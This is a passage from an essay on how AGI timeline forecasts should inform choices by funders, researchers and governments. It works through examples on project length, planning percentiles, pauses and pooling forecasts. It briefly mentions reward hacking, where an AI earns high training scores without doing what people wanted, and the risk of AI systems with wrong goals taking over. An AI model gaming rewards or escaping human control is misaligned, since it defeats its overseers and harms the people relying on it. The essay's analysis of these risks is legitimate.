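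Forecasters could choose AGI questions in the same way. Sarma and colleagues write that whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030 is a distinction "of limited operational consequence". This is true for Ana and Ben, because in both cases AGI would arrive before the slow project pays off. But the distinction would be decisive for a project that will finish in 2029. More work on that question is worthwhile only if somebody has such a project and would change their plans based on the answer.

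Whether a forecast is worth its cost also depends on how many people use it. Suppose each unit in the example is worth $100,000, and a study that is right 70% of the time costs $1 million. The study is worth $42,000 to Ana and $44,000 to Ben, so neither should pay for it alone. If 25 funders in Ana's position used the same study, it would be worth $1.05 million in total, slightly more than it cost.

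The institute's head expects that AI could soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper. At $10,000, the study would be well worth buying even for Ana alone. It is less certain that AI will make forecasts more accurate. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* considers the possibility that the best human forecasters already predict world events almost as well as they can be predicted. If AI made studies cheaper but they were still right only 60% of the time, Ana and Ben would need to combine several independent studies before the results could change either of their choices.

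## Which real decisions depend on timelines

Many people who work on AI safety and policy doubt that even a forecast that took little effort would change what they do. They argue that whether AGI is five or twenty-five years away, AI companies need better ways to assess risks, governments need staff who understand the technology, and safety researchers have plenty to do. But they usually grant that a plan for AGI next year would look very different from one for AGI in a century.

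A more precise version separates the median from the chance of a very early arrival. On this view, someone whose median moves from 15 years to 6 should change few of their plans, but someone whose probability of fully automated AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50% should change a lot. Simple arithmetic explains why moving the median by nine years matters so little.

### How long a project takes

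Assume that in every year AGI has the same chance of arriving, if it hasn't arrived already. If the median is m years away, the probability that AGI still hasn't arrived after n years is

2^(−n/m)

A project that takes n years, and is useless if AGI comes first, keeps that share of its value.

| Length of project | Value kept with a 6-year median | Value kept with a 15-year median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
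| 1 year | 89% | 95% | 1.1 |
| 3 years | 71% | 87% | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 56% | 79% | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 31% | 63% | 2.0 |
| 20 years | 10% | 40% | 4.0 |

For a three-year project, moving the median AGI forecast from 15 years away to 6 lowers the expected value by about a fifth. This would change someone's choice only if they had another option that was nearly as good. Raising the chance of AGI within three years from 20% to 50% has a larger effect, because the project then keeps 50% of its value instead of 80%. In this model, that increase is equivalent to the median falling from about nine years to three.

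Both changes matter because they make AGI more likely to arrive before the project is finished. People with short projects can therefore ignore most disagreements about medians, but the shorter median halves what people with ten-year projects can expect. Real forecasts rarely give every year the same chance, but most would show the same widening gap as projects get longer.

### Books and degrees

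In *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies this kind of reasoning to whether to write another book. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in that time. By this he means, loosely, AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. If the book would be worthless after that, its expected value is

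0.8 × V + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 × V

where V is its value if it comes out in time. Ord had assumed there wasn't time for another book, and concluded from this calculation that he had given the argument too much weight. He had also hesitated before writing *The Precipice*, his book about threats to humanity's future, because he thought AGI might be too close. That book did come out in time, though one success can't show that the odds were good.

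Ord can use the calculation to decide only if he compares the book with something else. If p is the chance that a slow option comes too late, it has to be worth more than 1/(1 − p) times as much as a quick one. This is another way of writing the switching probability. For Ord's book, the multiple is 1.25. Ben also gives a 20% chance of being too late, so his multiple for the slow project is 1.25 too, while Ana's is about 1.7. The slow project is actually worth 1.4 times as much as the quick one, so Ben chooses the slow project and Ana chooses the quick one. If the slow project were worth three times as much, anyone who put the chance of being too late below 67% should choose it.

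Ord thinks people's best option is quite often several times better than their second best, and in those cases a moderate disagreement about timelines won't change the choice. He also guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. This is good news for authors, but it also means that timelines change the decision in the other half of cases. That is a large effect for something that supposedly matters little. (The guess also takes some account of leverage, because work on AI safety may make more difference now, while few people are doing it.)

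Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, made a similar calculation for doctorates while working as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. At the time, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 9% chance that AGI, as their question defined it, had already arrived, and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, about six years later. Ruling out the first possibility raises the chance of arrival after January 2029 to 45% (41/91). If all work after AGI were useless, a career that started six years late would keep 45% of its value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made later work slightly more than twice as useful.

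Lawsen doesn't think anyone should take those percentages at face value, and expects people to learn more by asking how well a particular PhD suits them. Ana and Ben's forecasts support this advice. Suppose a four-year PhD starting in January 2027 would double the value of a student's later work if it suited them and add nothing if it didn't. To be worthwhile, the PhD would have to multiply that value by 1.7 on Ana's forecast and by 1.25 on Ben's, so both would recommend it to a student it suited and advise against it for a student it didn't. They would disagree only about a PhD that made the student's later work between 25% and 70% more valuable.

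A student still needs a rough AGI forecast, even if it isn't worth finding out whether Ana's or Ben's is better. Someone who never expected AGI would lose six years of a forty-year career, and would break even if the remaining 34 years were 18% more useful. Under the Metaculus forecast, the later work would have to be over 120% more useful to break even.

These calculations also undervalue slow options, because they leave out any benefits that come before the work is finished. Students publish research during a PhD, and authors talk about their ideas before their book comes out. Some people make a similar mistake when they abandon a project that would do the most good in 2029 because their median for AGI is 2028. They ignore what the project would achieve before 2028 and the 50% chance that AGI arrives later. They may then spend months looking for a faster project, which will often be worse,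 since they would probably already be doing it if it were better.

### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some researchers argue that timelines hardly affect how to do it, since the hardest problems need early work whether AGI is 30 or 100 years away. They think the difference between 30 and 100 years hardly matters even for very ambitious plans, such as buying up all the most advanced AI chips to slow development. Chipmakers would probably raise their prices within months and increase production within about two years. Buying the chipmakers themselves might work for about five years, until new companies replaced them. Either plan could help if AGI were less than five years away, but neither would make much sense if it were 30 or 100 years away.

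The example shows that a 70-year difference between forecasts can be irrelevant to a decision while a five-year difference is decisive. Most of the current dispute is over dates much closer than 30 years, and many research programmes would take about that long to finish. Consider a funder choosing between ten years of work on the theory of AI goals and immediately useful improvements to today's training methods. By the formula above, the theory would have to be worth 1.6 times as much as the improvements if the median forecast for AGI is 15 years away, and 3.2 times as much if it is 6 years away. A funder who thought the theory was worth twice as much would therefore fund it if the median were 15 years but not if it were 6.

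*Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) is an interview with a researcher who has much shorter timelines. Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a 1 in 3 chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year unless development slows down. He expects some practical methods to help with the next few generations of AI, such as fixing "reward hacks", in which an AI earns high scores in training without doing what people wanted, and building better systems for grading its work. But he doesn't think any single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. People who expected to have 30 years would have less reason to rely on this, because they could spend those years looking for a solution themselves.

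Very short timelines can also weaken the case for funding research of any kind, including alignment research. If a problem needs at least five years of work and AGI will probably arrive in two, adding researchers is unlikely to solve it in time. A funder might then do more good by helping to slow development.

### Governments and funders

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on timelines. They call some investments robust across scenarios, meaning they are worthwhile whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from methods very different from today's. For governments, these investments include technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. For AI companies they include safety research, and for research funders they include better ways to measure what AI can do.

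Other policies make sense only on some timelines. Strict near-term safety requirements assume that AGI may come soon, whereas a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers assumes that it won't. Sarma and colleagues want governments to state such assumptions openly and reconsider them as evidence arrives.

The division is useful, but even a "robust" policy may not work on every timeline. A testing institute that takes four years to build would be valuable if AGI arrived in 2030 or 2050, but would have barely started by 2027. A government that took short timelines seriously might still build the institute, but would also lend existing experts to testing straight away.

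In labour policy, some parts of a decision depend on timelines more than others. A government can wait for job losses before it pays out more unemployment insurance, but it can't wait until then to create the system that makes the payments. Sarma and colleagues expect new benefits and retraining programmes to need years of legislative and administrative work. A government could safely put off that work for a while if mass unemployment were 20 years away, but it would need to start now if mass unemployment might be three years away.

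People who agree that a policy is worthwhile still have to decide how much to spend on it. Suppose a programme would prevent a loss of 100 units if AGI arrives within ten years and would otherwise achieve nothing. A government that sees a 20% chance of AGI arriving by then should pay at most 20 units, while one that sees a 40% chance should pay up to 40.

Timelines can affect spending that has nothing to do with AI. A philanthropic fund might consider a technology against pandemics that will take 30 years to have an effect. If the fund's median forecast puts AGI 20 years away, and it thinks AGI would make the technology obsolete, the technology keeps only about 35% of its value. A project with quicker results, such as better protective equipment, looks much more attractive.

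Policy advisers also need to know which politicians will be in office when AGI arrives. Ord used a forecast of Kokotajlo's to calculate a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive during the current American presidential term, which ends in January 2029. The chance was 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. An adviser with this forecast should put serious effort into persuading the current administration, but should also look for support that will outlast it. An adviser who wanted the same policies but accepted the much later dates of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel could concentrate on laws and institutions, and pay less attention to who is president now.

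Knowing that something is coming doesn't always help people prepare for it. Between 2020 and 2022, people working on policy at OpenAI were confident that AI would become much better at producing text and images, but this helped them less than one might expect because they still had to study the risks of each system once it existed, coordinate with other companies and alert people who had ignored the earlier predictions. The technology scholar David Collingridge described a related dilemma. Regulators who act early know too little, but by the time they know enough, the technology is hard to change. He recommended that regulators choose measures they can reverse, and revise them often.

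Governments that follow Collingridge's method need less advance knowledge of when AGI will arrive, but the method takes time. If each revision takes two years, a government has five attempts to get a policy right when AGI is ten years away, and only one when it is two years away. The method is therefore a good response to uncertainty about details but a poor response to the possibility that AGI is very close.

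A forecasting model can help governments react faster even if nobody trusts the date it currently predicts. The AI Futures Project could work out how unexpected METR's autumn estimate was because it already had a model to enter it into. Someone without a model would have had to interpret the estimate while also deciding how to respond. People who disagree about a model's inputs can still use it to agree on which facts to watch, which may be more useful than agreeing on a date.

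### Whether to pause AI development

Whether to support an indefinite pause in AI development can depend on timelines, because a pause also delays any benefits AI would bring. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2060 could reasonably want several more years of those benefits before stopping. Campaigners for an indefinite pause want one on any timeline because they think the danger is already too high. Their position holds on every timeline only for people who think the danger outweighs the benefits even when it is distant.

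Campaigners also have to decide whether to argue about dates. One suggestion is to leave most disagreements about timelines alone, but to argue hard for an early date whenever the chance of AGI within two years seems to exceed about 25%. This rule would avoid a lot of argument, but it could fail if progress depended on one sudden discovery, because the chance might stay below 25% until it was too late to persuade anyone. People who expect such a discovery would do better to argue that AGI could come with little warning.

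Some proposed pauses depend on timelines much more directly. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Otherwise, Patel explains, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still rapidly improving, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their systems going wrong. If it takes two years to make the companies secure, and there is a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence each year, there is a 56% chance that superintelligence arrives first. With a 2% chance each year, that falls to 4%, and the companies could probably improve their security without pausing.

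In November 2026, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Erdil, two forecasters who disagree about timelines, about what to do about AI (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil now works at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil at around 20%, that an "intelligence explosion" would happen before 2029 and produce AI more competent than any human expert. In an intelligence explosion, AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems that improve the research further.

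Erdil's doubts are mostly about whether this could happen through better software alone. The AI systems would have fixed computing power and roughly fixed data, apart from any data they generated themselves. They would have to keep finding much more efficient ways to use both, perhaps making ten years of progress in six months. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that they could. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to become fully automated in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects current systems' weaknesses, such as needing far too much data to learn, to disappear relatively quickly after that.

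Although their probabilities are about as far apart as Ana's and Ben's, they agreed on much of what to do. Patel had expected a debate. Both said that the difference between 20% and 50% wasn't huge, and that with either number society needs a realistic plan for how AI might transform the world. They also agreed that "we should stop antagonizing China" if a global treaty will be necessary to make superintelligence go well. Both are probably far above the switching probability for making a realistic plan, as Ana and Ben are for the cheap emergency plan.

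Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree about slowing down. Kokotajlo thinks that unless AI companies slow down substantially, people will probably lose control within a couple of years to AI systems with the wrong goals. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal he co-wrote, is described by Lawfare as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause.

Their timelines explain only part of the disagreement. They also disagree about how well future AI systems will treat people, and about how reassuring it is that current ones mostly seem nice. As a hypothetical example, suppose one person gives an intelligence explosion a 50% chance and thinks it would go badly 70% of the time, while another gives it a 20% chance and thinks it would go badly 20% of the time. The overall chance of disaster is 35% for the first person and 4% for the second. If a pause is worthwhile whenever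 that chance is above 12%, only the first person should support it.

If these two people swapped timelines and kept their other views, the first would get 14% and the second 10%, and neither would change their mind about the pause. If they swapped views about how an explosion would go, the first would get 10% and the second 14%, and both would change their minds. With these numbers, someone trying to settle the argument about pausing should spend more time on how AI will behave and less on when it will become so powerful.

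Timelines may still matter to when a pause should begin. The interview's subtitle gives a reason to wait, since it says people still wouldn't understand what is at stake if development paused now. Waiting a year might build more support for a pause, but an intelligence explosion could happen in the meantime. If the risk is spread evenly, as the formula above assumes, a 20% chance of an explosion within three years means about a 7% chance in the first year, and a 50% chance means about 21%. Someone could reasonably accept a 7% risk to gain public support but refuse a 21% risk.

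We should know more about who is right by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but he expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI does these things but remains far from superintelligence at the end of 2027, Kokotajlo will have to move his dates later. But anyone who waits for that result before deciding whether to support a pause accepts the risk of waiting a year.

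## What a single date leaves out

Most AGI forecasts reach the public as a single year. Sarma and colleagues rate such dates among the least reliable signals about AGI. Even someone who trusts a date completely may not know what to do based on it.

Suppose a funder has to make the same choice between two projects as Ana and Ben, and hears from four other forecasters. Two put their median at the end of 2035 and two at the end of 2060.

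| Median | Chance of AGI by the end of 2030 | Expected value of the slow project | Better project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 15% | 11.9 | Slow |
| 2035 | 35% | 9.1 | Quick |
| 2060 | 5% | 13.3 | Slow |
| 2060 | 35% | 9.1 | Quick |

The two forecasters with a median of 2035 should choose different projects. The one who gives AGI a 15% chance by the end of 2030 expects steady progress and puts another 35% on 2031 to 2035. The one who gives it a 35% chance by then thinks today's methods will either lead to AGI soon or get stuck, and so puts only 15% on those five years. The forecaster with the same 35% and a median of 2060 also thinks today's methods may get stuck, but expects their replacements to take decades.

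A funder who compared only medians would therefore see a 25-year disagreement between the two forecasters who both give a probability of 35%, even though they favour the same project. The funder needs the probability of AGI by the end of 2030, because this choice depends on whether AGI arrives by then. For a project that finishes in 2040, the funder would need the probability by 2040.

A median is sometimes enough to choose between the projects. Anyone whose median falls before the end of 2030 gives AGI at least a 50% chance by then. That is well above the switching probability of 28.6%, so they should choose the quick project. A later median means only that the chance is below 50%, which could be on either side of 28.6%. The date by which the forecaster gives AGI a 28.6% chance of arriving would always settle the choice. The quick project is better if that date falls before the end of 2030,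 and the slow one is better if it falls later.

Forecasters disagree about how probability is spread over the years as well as about the median, often because they disagree about what will happen if today's methods stop improving. Medians would also be enough if every forecast had the same shape. For example, if AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year until it arrives, a median nine years away always implies a chance of about 26.5% within four years.

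### Choosing a date to be ready by

Some plans do need a single date. Suppose a government is setting a deadline for its AGI emergency plans and thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2035 or 2062. The best deadline depends on how harmful it would be to finish the plans too late compared with too early.

If each year of error does the same harm, whether the plans are early or late, the government should choose the median, 2035, which gives an average error of 11 years. If the harm grows with the square of the error, so that missing by ten years is a hundred times as bad as missing by one, it should choose the mean, 2042. The average error rises to about 13 years, but the largest possible error falls from 27 years to 20. The most likely year is the best choice only when all wrong answers are equally bad, as in a competition to name the exact year.

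The mean is hard to use for AGI because it depends heavily on the latest dates, which forecasters know least about. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 20% chance that AGI would arrive after 2100 or never, so calculating a mean from that forecast requires guessing how late AGI might arrive.

Being late is probably worse than being early. Suppose each year of being late costs nine units and each year of being early costs one. Moving the planned date forward by a year saves nine units if AGI arrives before that date and wastes one if it arrives after. If F is the probability that AGI arrives before the planned date, the government should keep moving the date forward as long as

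9 × F > 1 × (1 − F)

This holds until F falls to 10%, so the government should be ready by the 10th percentile of its forecast. In general, the right percentile is E/(E + L), where E is the loss from being a year early and L is the loss from being a year late. If the two losses are equal, this gives 50%, the median. In the example, the average loss is 13 units if the government is ready by 2029 and 27 if it waits until 2035.

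The rule assumes that being ten years late is ten times as bad as being one year late. But some plans fail completely if they are late at all. If having no plan when AGI arrives would be 50 times as bad as the burden of keeping one ready for a year, the government should have a plan ready in any year when the chance of AGI arriving is above 2%.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

A government that plans for the 10th percentile needs forecasters who take early dates seriously without ignoring late ones. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord argues that most people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of asking whether timelines are short or long.

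Ord's main reason for avoiding a narrow forecast is that experts disagree. To hold one, a person has to think it very unlikely that equally well-informed people who disagree are seeing things more clearly. Ord thinks they are about half the time. Many of those people also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge well.

The argument resembles the conciliatory view of disagreement, and a steadfast philosopher could reject the claim that Ana and Ben would each be the better judge of the evidence about half the time. But to justify a narrow forecast, Ana would have to be almost certain that she has weighed the evidence better than Ben, and thinking this probable would not be enough.

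Ord also points out that well-known forecasters already give wide ranges of dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval (10th to 90th percentile) ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years away.

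The two medians are eight years apart, but the 10th percentiles, 2027 and 2029, differ by about two. A government that considered being a year late nine times as bad as being a year early would plan for the 10th percentile, so it would choose similar dates under either forecast, even though one man is famous for short timelines and the other argues against committing to them.

In Ord's breakdown of Kokotajlo's forecast by presidential term, the most likely term gets only 35%, so anyone who planned only for that term would probably be wrong. Ord imagines a smart policymaker hearing the forecast and replying that Kokotajlo has no idea when AGI will arrive. He thinks this is a better summary than "4 years", which most people would take to mean three to five, though he grants that it undersells the forecast. The forecast is much more useful for the two-project choice than the policymaker's summary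 suggests, because a median of 2030 is enough to make the quick project better.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing uncertainty. A minister might hear that experts consider many dates credible and choose the most convenient one, like a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because the experts think it may not. Others might wait for the uncertainty to go away, but Ord expects it to last until it is too late for anything but crude responses.

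A date also doesn't show how different the world will be by then. If transformative AI arrived in 2028, Ord would expect the same American president and most of the same companies and technologies. By 2035 there might be different leading companies, mass unemployment, or a Chinese chip industry that had overtaken its rivals. A government that moved its forecast from 2028 to 2035 would therefore need to rethink its plan as well as postpone it.

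Even a broad forecast can go out of date quickly. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast gave a probability that top-expert-level AI would arrive by January 2029. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a higher probability that it would arrive before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

### How a most likely year became a prediction

*AI 2027* is a careful forecast that reached a large audience with a single year in its title. That year was Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing, but by publication in April 2025 his median had moved to 2028, and the other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Co-author Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the year because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely one, "and because it would be annoying to change". He suggested treating the scenario as roughly an "80th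 percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four-fifths of possible futures would be slower.

In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticised several newspapers for implying that the group had been confident about 2027. Some had also made the revision look larger than it was by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. Kokotajlo's most likely year had moved by one year, from 2027 to 2028, and his median by about two and a half, from 2028 to the end of 2030. Comparing his old most likely year with his new median gives a delay of about three and a half years.

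The newspapers were only partly to blame. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the group's website had calculated from Lifland's inputs, although the website explained this.

Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole group if 2027 passes without AGI, because most people think they can start complaining once a named year arrives. A later year in the title would have delayed that problem but given less warning of an early arrival, which the authors considered quite possible and which now looks more likely than it did when they wrote.

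Lifland defended the level of detail in the *AI 2027* scenario in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). A vague story is more likely to be true, but he thinks working through a specific one is valuable even if it is unlikely to happen exactly as written. The approach attracted attention, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*.

Detail also makes a scenario easier to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which the scenario had placed in 2027, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo now uses this comparison as one of his forecasting methods, and in August it led him to move his date for automated coding a month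 earlier. So the scenario helped its authors update their forecasts, even though none of them had a median of 2027 when they published it.

### Three to five numbers

Even someone who accepts all this could object that most people can't use a probability distribution. People who ask a friend when AGI will arrive rarely want a graph, and an answer such as "maybe between 2030 and 2040" can sound too vague to be useful.

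Forecasters could publish the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles instead of a single date. American colleges report admitted students' test scores this way, and teenagers and their parents can understand them. Adding the 5th and 95th percentiles would give some idea of the extremes.

Three numbers would be enough for the funder with four forecasts to tell the low ones from the high ones. The forecasters who put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 5% or 15% would have a 25th percentile after that date, and the two at 35% would have one before it. This works because the switching probability happens to be close to 25%. A funder who used the 25th percentile as a cut-off would choose wrongly if the chance were 27%, but would lose only about 0.2 units.

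Suppose a government is considering an emergency plan that is worthwhile if the chance of AGI before a given date is above 1%. It would learn little from a forecast's 25th percentile and more from the 5th. If the 5th percentile falls before that date, the chance is at least 5% and the plan is worthwhile. If it falls after, the chance could still be above or below 1%.

If forecasters know what their audience has to decide, they can give the probability of AGI by the relevant deadline. "A one in five chance by the end of 2030" is no harder to understand than a median, and Ben can use it to choose his project. For a general audience with many different deadlines, one sentence can convey most of what a graph would: leading forecasters can't rule out AGI before 2030, and they think it will probably arrive before 2040.

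### Weighing dates by leverage

People who want to influence how AGI turns out also need to know when their work would make the most difference. Leverage is how much difference a given effort makes if AGI arrives at a given time. The weight that a date should get in someone's plans is therefore

planning weight = probability × leverage

rescaled so that the weights add up to 1.

Suppose Ben's quick project would yield 20 units of good instead of 10 if AGI arrived by the end of 2030, because few other people would have had time to help. It would still yield 10 otherwise. Ben gives early AGI a 20% chance, so he expects 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10 = 12 units from the quick project and 11.2 from the slow one. He should now choose the quick project, as Ana does, although his forecast hasn't changed. Doubling the value of the early case raises its planning weight to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.8), or a third, which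 is above the switching probability.

The leading reply to Ord is that forecasts should be broad, but most people working on AI risk should still focus on short timelines because their work has more leverage there. If AGI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem and the danger will probably be greater. Work is also easier to aim at a world that closely resembles today's. Work aimed at an early AGI should remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, whereas work aimed at a late AGI may be useless if AGI comes early.

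Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Later dates leave more time to understand the problem and to gather money and people. The effective altruism community has grown by roughly 10–25% a year, and eight more years at that rate would give it about two to six times its present resources.

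By the note's rough estimates, a future in which people avoid an AI takeover would be 30–50% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a sudden arrival makes it easier for a few people to seize power. At the top of that range, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

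If AGI is only a year or two away, experienced researchers who can start immediately may well still do useful work. Funders may not, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in that time. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by protecting democracy, probably have the most leverage if AGI is more than ten years away. Two people with identical forecasts could therefore be right to plan for different dates.

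Some reasons for focusing on an early or late date depend on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks AI will probably go well may see most of the danger if AGI arrives unusually early, and should work to prevent disaster in that case. Someone who thinks AI will probably go badly may see the best hope if AGI arrives late, and should prepare to make the most of it.

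Another of Delaney's reasons to focus on short timelines is that it is easier to switch from a short-term plan to a long-term one than the reverse. On the other side, Delaney notes that movements and some international agreements need time to grow, young people will have more influence later in their careers, and a future government may be more willing to regulate AI. Delaney finds the case for short timelines slightly stronger and tentatively suggests focusing on the 30th percentile, which on Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast would mean early 2029 instead of late 2030. Delaney calls this very simplistic, since in theory people should consider every date, and thinks people in AI companies should focus on earlier dates than high-school students should.

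The example of a master's degree shows how much leverage can matter. A student could start a two-year degree in public policy in January 2027 or take a policy job straight away. The degree would make the student's work 40% more effective until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. If the student assumes a single date for AGI, the end of 2033, the two options are equally good, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years of work that is 40% better.

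The example then replaces the arrival date with a distribution of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which may be before or after AGI arrives. A rough estimate puts 15% of these decisions, weighted by importance, before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest later. Through 2036, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63, so the degree is slightly better.

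But if work before 2029 has three times as much leverage, the job's score rises to 3 × 15 + 25 + 20 = 90 while the degree's stays at 63. The factor of three is little more than a guess, adapted from a survey about a slightly different question, but the job scores higher with any factor above 1.2. The student would learn more by checking whether the degree would add 40% than by refining that guess, since the degree would have to add 100% to match the job with a factor of three.

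### When the choice changes the forecast

Ana and Ben can treat the probability of AGI as fixed because neither project affects when it arrives, but governments and AI companies often can't. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help decision-makers judge whether a particular action would change that chance. They think this is one reason decision-makers have underused forecasts, and they recommend conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome under each possible policy.

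Suppose a government could limit the computing power available to AI companies at a cost of 5 units, and AGI by the end of 2030 would cause a loss of 100 units. Two advisers both put the chance of AGI by then at 30% without the limits. One thinks the limits would reduce it to 10%, which would save 20 units on average and justify the cost. The other thinks they would reduce it only to 29%, which would save 1 unit on average and not justify the cost. The advisers should therefore recommend opposite policies even though they have the same forecast.

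Ana and Ben could also agree on the policy despite their different timelines. If she thought the limits would reduce her 41% to 31%, and he thought they would reduce his 20% to 10%, both would expect to save 10 units and would support the policy, because only the size of the reduction affects this choice.

The AI Futures Project has moved towards forecasts of this kind. Its dates now assume no deliberate slowdown. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their model to simulate the training of the leading AI system, so they can now estimate how much a policy that reduced computing power would delay each milestone.

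An overall probability of AGI by a given date can leave out information that some decisions require. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by that date without a slowdown and 10% with one, and puts the chance of a slowdown at 30%. The overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10% = 38%. A student choosing a degree should use the 38%, because they can't control whether a slowdown happens, but a government deciding whether to impose one needs to compare the 50% with the 10%.

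The group's next scenario, *AI 2040*, could cause the opposite misunderstanding to *AI 2027*, because the year in its title is a goal. According to Axios, *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. Someone who compared only the titles might think the group had moved its forecast 13 years later, but its members fear that superintelligence will come much sooner unless people act.

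Publishing a forecast can change what happens. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about the growth of computer chips. Chipmakers came to use it as a shared schedule, and Moore later called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since any company that fell behind would lose to its competitors. A widely read forecast of early AGI could attract investment that brings AGI closer, or persuade governments to delay it. Forecasters who want to help a government choose would have to allow for both effects, and they have little evidence about which is larger.

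## How to choose when the weights stay in dispute

Several methods let people choose without first agreeing on a single probability. The sceptical argument, that forecasts can't guide a choice when disagreement about them lasts, wrongly assumes that people must agree first. Suppose a funder has no view of their own, hears 41% from Ana and 20% from Ben, and must back either the quick project or the slow one.

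### Averaging the forecasts

Pooling uses a formula to combine several people's probabilities into one. The simplest formula is the average, which here is 30.5%. At that probability, the slow project is worth only 9.73 units, so the quick project is the better choice.

Another common formula averages the logarithms of the odds, which is equivalent to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. Ana's odds are 0.695 to 1 and Ben's are 0.25 to 1, so the pooled odds are 0.417 to 1, or about 29%. The slow project is then worth 9.88 units, and the funder still chooses the quick one.

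The log-odds formula has the technical advantage of giving the same result whether the funder pools the forecasts before or after news that changes Ana's and Ben's odds by the same factor. If the news doubles their odds of AGI by the end of 2030, the funder gets 45.5% either way. With the plain average, the funder gets 46.7% by pooling before the news and 45.7% by pooling after it. But the plain average is the right formula for a funder who thinks that either Ana or Ben has the correct probability and wants to allow for both possibilities.

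The choice of weights matters more than the choice of formula here. If the funder gives Ben's forecast 60% of the weight in a plain average, the pooled probability falls to 28.4%, and the slow project, now worth 10.02 units, becomes the better choice. Equal weights also need defending, because the 30.5% they produce is exactly what someone would get by giving the trend model a weight of 0.4, the bottleneck model 0.35 and the model based on past inventions 0.25. Pooling therefore replaces two disputed weighting schemes with a third.

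The funder also has to decide whose forecasts to include. If a third forecaster joined at 20%, the plain average would be 27% and the slow project would win. The newcomer's forecast would be a good reason to switch if they had reached it independently, but not if they had learned to forecast from Ben.

Past accuracy is the obvious basis for the weights, and Sarma and colleagues cite research in which weighting forecasters by it substantially improved the combined forecast. But they describe extending this to distant events as an open problem. They also describe an experiment in which Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test results between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin in the first year. By the second, machine learning researchers had improved their calibration, but superforecasters' estimates were still too low. A funder could reasonably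 use this to give less weight to superforecasters who expect slow progress, but couldn't tell from it whether Ben deserves 40% of the weight or 60%.

Still, debating weights instead of forecasts can narrow the dispute. Suppose the funder's advisers can't agree on Ben's share, but all put it between 40% and 70%. The pooled probability is then between 26.3% and 32.6%. The advisers would still disagree about which project to back, but a wrong choice would lose at most about 0.6 units on average, compared with up to 1.74 if the funder couldn't rule out either original forecast.

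### Keeping the whole range

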